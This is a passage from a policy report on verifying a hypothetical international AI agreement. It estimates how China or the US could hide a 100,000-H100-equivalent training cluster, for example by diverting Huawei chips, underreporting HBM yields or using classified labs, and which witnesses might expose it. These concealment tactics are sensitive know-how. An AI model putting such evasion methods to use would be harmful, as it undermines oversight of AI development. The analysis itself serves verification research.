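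The smuggling estimate is the weakest. Epoch AI counted any monthly revenue above the usual level at CoAsia and Faraday, the two companies in the alleged smuggling scheme described earlier, as sales of smuggled HBM. It assumed a price of $15 a gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result "highly speculative", and the extra revenue could have an innocent explanation.

For Chinese HBM, the model uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT's capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's output and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so most of the new capacity comes too late to add to the 2026 total. The timing assumptions alone cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, so a faster start at CXMT could raise it substantially.

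### Newer reports on CXMT and the 950DT

Reports from the second half of 2026 suggest that CXMT is making progress on HBM3E but is not yet producing it in large volumes. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, a trial stage before a factory has proved its process, and said mass production could follow in 2027. In late October, a source told Reuters that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. In testing, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous-generation HBM3.

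This makes 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look optimistic for 2026, unless CXMT and XMC also supply a lot of older HBM. The 950DT can use HBM3. If most of the chips don't arrive until 2027, a cluster built only from them would need more than the entire 2026 supply.

Huawei's launches have kept to schedule or run ahead of it, though launch dates don't show how many chips it can make. Xu promised the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported in September that large systems of 950 chips were already in commercial use. Huawei also planned to open a cloud service running on them in China on September 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

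The next generation, the Ascend 960, offers better evidence that memory is still short. In 2025 Huawei planned to connect 15,488 of these chips in one system, with about 288 gigabytes of memory each. The system it presented in September 2026 has 4,096 chips and, judging from the rounded total, about 250 gigabytes each. 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a Taiwanese broadcaster's report, cites an expert who attributes the smaller system to limited HBM and production capacity. It also reports Xu's admission that Huawei can't meet demand even within China. Technical advantages could also explain the smaller system, but it is harder for them to explain the reduced memory per chip.

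### Which chips could fill the hidden cluster

On average, each Ascend unit made in 2026 provides about 0.59 H100-equivalents. The hidden cluster would therefore need

100,000 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 170,000 units,

or 11 percent of the year's output. This is a useful measure of the sacrifice, but a state would probably choose one kind of chip, because a training run on mixed chips often has to wait for the slowest.

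| Chip used | Units needed | Share of the 2026 supply of that chip | Outside suppliers of memory or dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C with foreign HBM | 128,000 | 30% | Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, mostly in the past; possibly smugglers |
| 950DT with Chinese HBM | 200,000 | 83% | None |
| 950PR with slower Chinese memory | 200,000 | 27% | None |

The 910C version would be the easiest to build in 2026, because it needs the fewest chips and mostly uses parts China already has. The state might have to avoid any memory smuggled in 2025, because the brokers who supplied it would be independent parties.

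These brokers could gain a lot from leniency, because they have already broken export laws in countries that can punish them. But a broker would probably know only that the memory went to China. A confession would reveal the smuggling and perhaps the quantity, which might lead a verifier to ask where the memory was. A state that relied entirely on smuggled HBM for the cluster would need 2.5 times the amount Epoch AI estimates for 2026, so it would have to use more brokers or buy more from each.

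The 950DT version avoids foreign memory. Huawei would design the chips, SMIC would make the processors, and CXMT and XMC would make the HBM. The Chinese state can command all four. Foreign companies would still have made many of the machines these companies use. For example, the Japanese company DISCO makes tools that grind memory wafers thin enough to stack, but it would see only a memory factory buying ordinary equipment.

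Xu described a system of 8,192 950DT chips that fills 160 cabinets and 1,000 square meters. The hidden cluster would equal about 24 of these systems and fill about 3,900 cabinets and 24,000 square meters of floor, not counting space for cooling and power equipment. It would also need 800,000 stacks of HBM, or about a million if a fifth of the chips failed in assembly.

The 950PR version is probably the best choice for a state that wants only Chinese memory and can't wait. Huawei doesn't market this chip for training, but training, like prefill, reuses each number many times after fetching it. The slower memory would waste some of the chip's computing power but wouldn't make training impossible, and a government with enough electricity might accept that waste.

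### What would be missing from Huawei's declared output

Suppose an agreement required Huawei to declare how many chips it made. If Huawei secretly kept back 11 percent, a verifier would struggle to tell from the total, because outside estimates differ by far more. McGuire reports that the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire also tried a deliberately aggressive assumption of 800,000, which is now Epoch AI's main estimate for the year. The lowest and highest figures differ by 600,000 chips, enough to fill more than four hidden clusters.

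Huawei's announcements don't show where all its chips went. In September it said it had deployed more than 1,000 systems of 910C chips, according to TechNode. At 384 chips each, these would hold about 384,000. But in Epoch AI's model, Huawei makes 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025. Many of the other 226,000 probably went into smaller systems, but outsiders couldn't tell from the announcement whether 128,000 of them had gone to a secret site.

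Poor yields would give a state another way to hide chips. If 30 percent of the HBM stacks from CXMT and XMC worked but the companies reported 25 percent, they would be recording one working stack in six as scrap. Both figures are within the range that sources gave Reuters, so neither would look suspicious.

Underreporting yields wouldn't be enough to hide secret production of the 950DT version in 2026. The state would have to take more than 60 percent of all the good HBM made in China, so the companies would have to report a 30 percent yield as about 11 percent. Customers would also notice, because only about 40,000 of the 950DTs with Chinese HBM would be left, enough for five of the large systems that Huawei has just begun selling.

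Smaller diversions could pass for part of the general shortage. Domestic chips will make up nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, according to TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), so buyers have few alternatives and already expect delays. Large imports of Nvidia chips would make a diversion even less noticeable, because cloud companies would have less reason to ask what had happened to their Huawei orders. McGuire calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200s would probably give China more computing power than it could make in a year before 2028 or 2029, but TrendForce considers such shipments highly uncertain.

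### How time removes the need for foreign memory

A state can become independent of a foreign supplier by stockpiling or by waiting for its own industry to grow. China has done some of both with high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The stockpile lets Huawei build chips from memory that Samsung has already supplied, without new deliveries. A state that planned a breach in 2024 could have set aside 1.3 million of the 13 million stacks, about 10 percent, and built 128,000 910Cs from them at any time since. Finished chips can run for years after Huawei has used its last Korean stack.

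A state that kept no reserve is close to losing the advantage of stockpiled parts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026, while Chinese HBM production is still small. It projects that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. By then, CXMT would be able to produce 100,000 HBM wafers a month, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026.

| Year | Output with Chinese HBM only (H100-equivalents) | Share the hidden cluster would take |
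|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 121,000 | 83% |
| 2027 | About 350,000, if growth is steady | 29% |
| 2028 | Just under 1 million | About 10% |
| 2030 | 12 to 18 million in an optimistic case | Less than 1% |

The 2030 figure is very rough. It assumes China's memory factories process 2 million wafers a month, well above another estimate of 1.4 million, and that 30 percent of those wafers are used for HBM. The trend to 2028 is more reliable, although it also depends on CXMT improving its yields.

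On these figures, a state that insisted on Chinese HBM would find it hardest to build the cluster unnoticed in 2026 and 2027. By 2028, CXMT and XMC could hide the diversion in their reported yields. They would need to conceal about 7 percent of their good HBM, for instance by reporting a yield of 60 percent as 56 percent. The state could hide the diversion even more easily by taking chips gradually. From 2026 to 2028, the cluster would use about 7 percent of Huawei's total output of chips with Chinese HBM.

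Using newer chips wouldn't necessarily reduce the memory needed. An Ascend 960 has about the computing power of one H100, so the cluster would need only 100,000 of them. But with 250 gigabytes each, those chips would need 25 million gigabytes of HBM. The 200,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 19 million if they had the 96-gigabyte configuration that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

### Would a weaker Chinese cluster matter?

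Huawei is far behind Nvidia. Its 950 has half the computing power of a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as powerful as the 950 in the low-precision arithmetic often used to run models, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei hopes to catch up partly through LogicFolding, a way of stacking processor circuits, but the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia plans its own stacked chip for 2028.

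The difference in total output is even larger. Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, it would make about 0.5 percent as much in 2026 and 1 percent in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only 11 percent.

For an AI agreement, how the hidden cluster compares with the agreement's limits matters more. Scher and colleagues' draft sets fixed limits, including one on training that the cluster could pass in about seven hours at the speed assumed earlier. That speed treats a Huawei 910C as 79 percent as fast as an H100, based on its specifications. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs only about 60 percent as well, which would raise the time to about nine hours. Even if poor software cut the cluster's useful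 work to a tenth of the original assumption, it would pass the limit in less than three days.

Software could cause a more serious problem by stopping the training run altogether. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026). But China Telecom has since announced a model trained entirely on Huawei's hardware. A secret project would therefore likely face delays and need more help from Huawei's specialists, but it probably wouldn't fail.

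The cluster could be better at running a finished model than its rating suggests. A 950DT has about as much memory bandwidth as an H100 but only half the computing power. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates text, so 200,000 of these chips might match up to 200,000 H100s at this task rather than 100,000.

How much a hidden cluster would matter depends mostly on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. If companies could keep training on millions of declared chips, a state with 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would probably stay behind. Under a strict ban, the declared chips would be in monitored facilities and unavailable for large training runs, so the hidden cluster could be the most powerful one in the world doing forbidden work.

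A state could try to make up for weaker chips by building a much larger cluster, but it would then lose the advantage of diverting only a small number of chips. A cluster of 1 million H100-equivalents would take all the chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2028.

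## Whether AI laboratories are independent of the state

An AI laboratory would have more to report than any supplier of chips or memory, but whether it could report depends on which laboratory the state picks. China can choose between research institutes that its governments founded and private companies with suppliers, landlords and shareholders abroad. The US government doesn't own a company like DeepSeek, but it does own laboratories with some of the world's most powerful computers. Private organizations run nearly all of these laboratories.

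### China's state-founded institutes

Peng Cheng Laboratory opened in Shenzhen in 2018 with backing from the city and Guangdong province, and Shanghai AI Laboratory followed in 2020 with backing from Shanghai. Both train large language models, and neither has foreign shareholders who might question how the money was spent.

Peng Cheng has worked closely with Huawei. In 2021 researchers from the two organizations presented PanGu-α, a language model with up to 200 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 of Huawei's original Ascend 910 processors. TSMC made those processors but couldn't see how Peng Cheng used them.

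The institutes would know about a breach and take part in it throughout, but they answer to the governments that founded them. They would be the safest choice for a secret project if they were good enough, which is uncertain because China's leading models come from private companies. The state could send company researchers to an institute, much as it seems to have moved lithography engineers to Aishengna. Colleagues would wonder where each researcher had gone, but they would also be in China.

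### Private developers and their ties abroad

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which financed its early work. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models. Moonshot, a Beijing startup with venture investors, develops the Kimi models.

These companies don't always want what the government wants. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and other industries. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about building artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. But a company with its own ambitions may still be unable to refuse an order. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market debut of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant, and the next year they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. Foreign shareholders lost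 a great deal of money and could do nothing about it. Developers must also register a model with the internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public.

| Developer | How the state could enforce an order | Main foreign ties | What foreigners could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng Cheng and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Funding and appointments | Mostly hardware bought earlier | Very little |
| DeepSeek | Law, regulation and access to Chinese chips | Nvidia chips and software | Little after the sale, unless it asks for help |
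| Alibaba | Law and regulation | New York listing, a Singapore subsidiary, computing rented abroad | Spending, contracts and the size of rented clusters |
| Moonshot | Law and regulation | Computing rented abroad, venture investors | How much computing it rents, and when |

Venture investors could know more than ordinary shareholders, because a startup has to explain to them how much computing power it needs. But US rules in force since January 2025 bar Americans from new investments in Chinese companies that develop the largest models, so there will be fewer such investors over time.

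American AI companies can also learn something about Chinese developers' work through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. To distill an American model, a developer has to send questions to an American company. Chan cites a report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. The campaigns used networks of accounts to hide who was asking, but they still gave a foreign company some evidence of what Chinese developers were trying to build, which a chip sale would not provide. A secret laboratory could avoid this exposure by using only Chinese models.

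### DeepSeek's move to Ascend chips

DeepSeek once had direct contact with Nvidia's engineers. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said that Nvidia's Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice, and that they suggested improvements to Nvidia's chip design. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the visit to around 2024 and cites a person close to DeepSeek as saying that working with Huawei's Ascend and other Chinese chips was a priority for 2026. A supplier that discusses its customer's technical problems is much more likely to notice a secret project than one that only ships hardware, and Huawei is taking over that role at DeepSeek.

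Huawei and DeepSeek both benefit from their partnership. Shan and Patel (2026) point out in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips, while DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs. They expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. The system already handles heavy customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, half of all requests got the first piece of an answer within 277 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a commercial service, though DeepSeek reused earlier calculations for most of the input text.

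This software runs finished models. Training models on Ascend chips is harder, and DeepSeek, for example, failed to train R2 on them. Brokerage research in 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) describes Chinese companies using Ascend chips to answer users' questions and keeping their Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek's software also still supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Even so, publishing the code makes a secret project easier to staff. Anyone can download it, including engineers at Peng Cheng, who could then run a large model on Huawei's chips without help from DeepSeek or Nvidia. The state would have one less reason to involve a private developer.

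### The US rule on overseas data centers

Chinese companies can't freely import Nvidia's most advanced chips, but many have rented them in Southeast Asia. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts these rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, says in a press release that the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits (BIS 2026).

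Under the rule, anyone supplying advanced AI chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It applies equally to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is

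12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

which is less than 1 percent of the hidden cluster. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among connected sites, because the rule adds them together. Data centers that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned projects.

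The restrictions could seriously disrupt Moonshot's model development. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company rents computing power to train its models and gives priority to overseas providers. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but sources told Reuters that it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is behind schedule with a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed this partly on American companies' defenses against distillation and said the new rule could delay the model further.

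These delays are weak evidence of how quickly a state could act in secret. Moonshot is short of computing power because it has to rent it on the open market, whereas a government could order Huawei to supply a secret laboratory first. If Moonshot can no longer rent abroad, it will depend more on Chinese chips and data centers, which will give Beijing more power over it. Chan warns that US controls have pushed Chinese developers toward a "closed AI development loop" without American technology.

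### Whether losing foreign access also removes foreign witnesses

Managers of overseas data centers may be poor witnesses to a treaty breach, even though China can't replace them, they can contact a verifier safely, and the United States can cut off their supply of chips. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that ran Nvidia chips for other businesses, suggests that these managers often don't know who is using the computers, or have little reason to say.

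Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The same article reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. The United States has since blacklisted Megaspeed over the risk that chips could reach China illegally.

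Reuters obtained internal records of about $13.3 billion in agreements and transactions involving Megaspeed, some of which overlap. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the Reuters report as carried by The Straits Times, describes several deals with a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. One agreement added 44,820 petaflops of computing power. If that figure counts the same kind of operation as this report's earlier estimates, it is equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, almost half the hidden cluster. Another entry recorded a deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 Blackwell modules. At that price they were probably full racks of 72 chips each, with more combined computing power than 100,000 H100s. Reuters couldn't establish which deals went ahead or who used all the equipment.

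The companies that rented space to Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, may have known less than these records show. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix imported its own servers and installed them in rented data centers. A landlord in that position sees the racks and the electricity bill but may not know which customer is using the servers remotely. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). YTL denied helping to transfer chips to China and said it complied with US trade controls, according to *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China* (Malaysiakini, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because Alibaba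 could use chips in Johor without moving them to China.

There is no public sign that any of these landlords reported Megaspeed before journalists and US officials took an interest. DayOne, another data center company, cut ties with Speedmatrix only after the United States blacklisted it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). TSMC likewise reported its dies only when someone else was about to reveal them.

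The host government had mixed incentives. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*), and some of the projects depend on Chinese customers. But it also needs American chips. Malaysian officials had been visiting the data centers that Speedmatrix used, and the government said it was working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). By then, suspicion of smuggling had led banks to freeze about half of the financing for planned data centers.

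When Chinese developers moved abroad, the most useful result for a verifier was that they left documents outside China. Foreign courts and reporters can reach contracts, import declarations and bank guarantees in Singapore, Malaysia and California, even if the companies that signed them keep quiet. A Chinese developer that rents from China Telecom instead leaves similar documents in China, where a verifier can't demand them.

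The new rule should make the remaining witnesses better informed. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule requires data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on who owns and controls their customers, so a landlord can no longer safely avoid asking. However, Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also makes disputed claims about the legality of earlier arrangements. An operator might worry that applying for a license means confessing to an old offense with no promise of leniency. The Commerce Department could fix this by offering immunity to the first operator to disclose a network like Megaspeed's.

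All this matters less for the hidden cluster than it might seem, because the cluster would be in China, where a landlord in Johor could not see it. At most, the landlord might notice that a developer had stopped renting computing power without seeming to slow down, which would give a verifier a reason to ask questions. That clue disappears if US restrictions have already forced every Chinese developer to leave.

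### American laboratories with private operators

The US Energy Department has 17 national laboratories and runs only one of them, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, with its own staff. The rest are government-owned and contractor-operated. The government owns the land, buildings and computers, sets the mission and pays the costs. A contractor employs the scientists and manages the site for a fee. The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the University of California ran Los Alamos for the army.

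| Laboratory | Who runs it | A major computer | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | University of California, Texas A&M and Battelle, a nonprofit research company | Venado | HPE, with Nvidia chips |
| Lawrence Livermore | A partnership that includes the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel | El Capitan | HPE, with AMD chips |
| Oak Ridge | University of Tennessee and Battelle | Frontier | HPE, with AMD chips |
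| Argonne | University of Chicago | Aurora | Intel and HPE |

These machines mostly run scientific simulations, but newer ones are for AI. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, at Argonne. Each chip has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so a single government laboratory would have over 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as the hidden cluster.

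### What the Genesis Mission centralizes

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. The order required the energy secretary to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data, and AI models and agents in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. The secretary had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. The president's science adviser leads the program overall and coordinates the other participating agencies.

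The order puts more computing power and data under one official, but not the developers themselves. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A breach inside the platform might therefore involve more companies than a breach inside a single laboratory would have before.

A government could go much further. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which the US government brings all work on artificial general intelligence into a single program. The government might be able to do this under the Defense Production Act without nationalizing any company, because the act lets the president control the supply of essential goods and require firms to accept government contracts. If the government took all the leading chips, nobody else could train a leading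 model. It is uncertain whether courts or Congress would accept such a broad use of the law.

### Is a government laboratory a single actor?

The contractors are separate organizations, but they have little room to defy the government. In 2014 a drum of nuclear waste, badly packed at Los Alamos, burst in an underground store in New Mexico. The Energy Department later declined to extend the operator's contract, and a new partnership took over in 2018. Most of the staff stayed on under the new employer. The government's power to replace an operator while keeping most of its staff is close to the power a parent company had over its subsidiary in *Copperweld*.

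Unlike a wholly owned subsidiary, a contractor can leave. AT&T ran Sandia, another nuclear weapons laboratory, for more than four decades and gave it up in 1993. But a university that quit over a secret AI project would still have to keep the project's secrets, and the public might learn only that the laboratory had a new contractor.

Chip companies are more independent but know less about how their products are used. Nvidia has customers worldwide and would have a lot to lose if treaty members banned its products. It would probably know that a national laboratory had bought 100,000 chips, but such a purchase would be normal for a laboratory with declared AI computers. Software suppliers can also be unable to see how their products are used. In 2025 Los Alamos installed OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado and moved the computer to a classified network. OpenAI knew where its models were, but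 after that outside staff couldn't watch how the laboratory used them.

Classification makes all of these witnesses less useful. Anyone who discloses classified work without permission can go to prison, and each person learns only what their job requires. Federal security rules also bar foreign-controlled companies from classified projects unless they set up a barrier against that control, such as a separate American board. A secret American project would therefore screen out foreign partners from the start.

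Congress is a more serious obstacle to treating the United States as one actor, because it controls federal spending and doesn't take orders from the president. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips for the hidden cluster would cost about $3.1 billion. A laboratory would struggle to cover that from its ordinary budget. But it is only about 3 percent of the more than $100 billion that US intelligence agencies, whose detailed spending is secret, requested for 2025.

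Some members of Congress would normally learn of a program this large, but for the most sensitive programs, officials can limit the details to the leaders of the defense committees, perhaps only eight people. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a Senate subcommittee. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for doing so, a protection no contractor has. A senator could expose an AI breach the same way, and a foreign verifier would hear about it. But if those leaders had supported the program, they would have the same reasons to stay quiet as the officials running it.

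The Energy Department's inspector general can investigate from within and report to Congress, but not to a foreign verifier. The office has also become less secure. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general across the government. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but declined to reinstate the inspectors.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stronger checks for a centralized project, including a board that could block the training of new models, an internal audit team and a formal way for engineers to object. These would make it harder for a few officials to hide a breach from the rest of the government. They would be less useful to another country, because warnings would go to the board, senior officials and the project's own monitors. The plan also includes a team to develop ways of verifying international agreements, but that team would also be part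 of the project.

US courts and Congress can act against the president, and sometimes do, so the United States isn't a single actor in the way a Chinese state institute and its ministry are. But very few people in those branches would know about a classified program, so a handful of members of Congress could be the only ones able to oppose it.

### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

An American developer can object to how the government uses its AI. In a recent dispute, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

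Anthropic sued, and in August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

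Alibaba seems unlikely to take the Chinese military to court over how it uses Qwen. But Anthropic's dispute was over contract terms, which it could discuss in public. If it had learned of a classified treaty breach, its executives could have gone to prison for describing it. A developer that refuses to join a secret project also never learns what the project does, so the more principled companies may not know about a breach and be able to report it.

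The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. From the Pentagon's point of view, that is a sensible reason to prefer a supplier that hands over its model and has no further influence over it. Such a supplier would also be unable to see what the model was doing, as with OpenAI's models on the classified network at Los Alamos.

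## Individuals who could still report a state program

A state can shut every independent organization out of a breach, but it still needs people to build and run the cluster. Some of them may object to the work, fall out with their superiors or want to live abroad. Such people revealed several secret weapons programs in the twentieth century, even though the governments controlled the organizations involved and punished disclosure severely.

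### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it while secretly expanding its own program. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and military laboratories about 15,000 more.

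Most of these people officially knew only part of the truth. CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, describes three levels of explanation (CISSM 2013). The public explanation was civilian research, which made up about 15 percent of the work. Employees with more access heard that they were developing defenses against a biological attack. Only those with the highest clearance learned that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. Many others probably guessed. Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the program, said that only a child could have failed to see what the work was for.

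Someone who guessed the purpose of the work did not necessarily know that it broke a treaty. The newspaper Pravda reported that the convention had taken effect but didn't print the articles containing its main bans. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, learned of the violation only after defecting, according to The Spectator (1993). A defector has reasons to claim ignorance, but an AI agreement could remove that excuse by requiring each member to tell its AI workers exactly what the agreement forbids.

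Western governments had a warning in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and outsiders couldn't prove otherwise. In October 1989, Pasechnik defected to Britain during a business trip to France and described the whole network. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for more than 14 years.

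Britain and the United States kept the information private for a long time. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, reports that President George H. W. Bush didn't raise it with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, when they met that December. The two countries' ambassadors delivered a confidential protest in May 1990. Soviet leaders continued to deny everything, and officials misled even Gorbachev about the program. British and American experts first visited some of the sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious than before.

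A second senior defector, Biopreparat's deputy director Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992. Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, had already admitted that the program existed. That September Russia signed a statement acknowledging the violation and promising access to military laboratories. But the agreement also let Russia inspect Western sites, and according to CISSM, Russian negotiators stalled by arguing over reciprocity and procedure. Despite two senior witnesses and the signed admission, foreign experts never got into the military laboratories.

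Nearly all the information came from Biopreparat. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that the military officers who ran the program have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that its purpose was offensive. The numbers are too small to tell whether a state could prevent leaks by using military staff. CISSM mentions three defectors in all. At Biopreparat's defection rate, one would expect about one defector among 15,000 military employees, so finding none could easily be chance.

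### Dimona, Iraq and Al Kibar

Mordechai Vanunu ranked much lower than Pasechnik or Alibek. He was a technician at Dimona, Israel's nuclear center in the Negev desert, from 1976 to 1985. About 2,700 people worked there, but only around 150 could enter Machon 2, the underground factory where Vanunu worked. The factory had been making warheads for 20 years, according to *Revealed*, the Sunday Times article based on Vanunu's account (Hounam, 1986). Vanunu lost the job, apparently because he was suspected of being pro-Palestinian, and left Israel in January 1986 with film and notes, according to the indictment as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices ‘Profound Shock’ at Vanunu Spy Conviction*.

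Foreign governments already suspected that Israel had nuclear weapons. American inspectors had visited Dimona in the 1960s without finding the underground plant. Outside physicists used Vanunu's photographs to estimate that Israel had 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most analysts had assumed. But Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so no international body could demand an inspection, and the government continued to neither confirm nor deny having the weapons.

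Before the article appeared, an Israeli agent lured Vanunu to Rome, and others took him back to Israel. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent most of that time in isolation and still faced limits on his movements after his release in 2004, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Nuclear Leaker Vanunu Returns to Israel*.

Inspectors were already in Iraq when its most important defector left. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and sent a commission, UNSCOM, to check. Iraq's biological program dated from at least 1974 and probably employed a few hundred people. By late 1990, Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, according to Iraqi statements that Davis cites. For four years after the war, Iraq admitted at most to defensive research. UNSCOM then traced imports of far more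 bacterial growth medium than Iraqi hospitals could use. On July 1, 1995, Iraq conceded that it had produced biological agents but still denied putting them in weapons.

Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan after a family power struggle. The government hurried to reveal what it expected Kamel to reveal. Within two weeks it admitted filling weapons and led inspectors to a chicken farm that held more than half a million pages of documents, which it accused Kamel of hiding. This resembled the race to confess among cartel members, except that Iraq was trying to limit the damage and could not win immunity. In February 1996 Kamel returned to Iraq on a promise of pardon and was dead within days. UNSCOM destroyed the main production plant, Al-Hakam, later that year.

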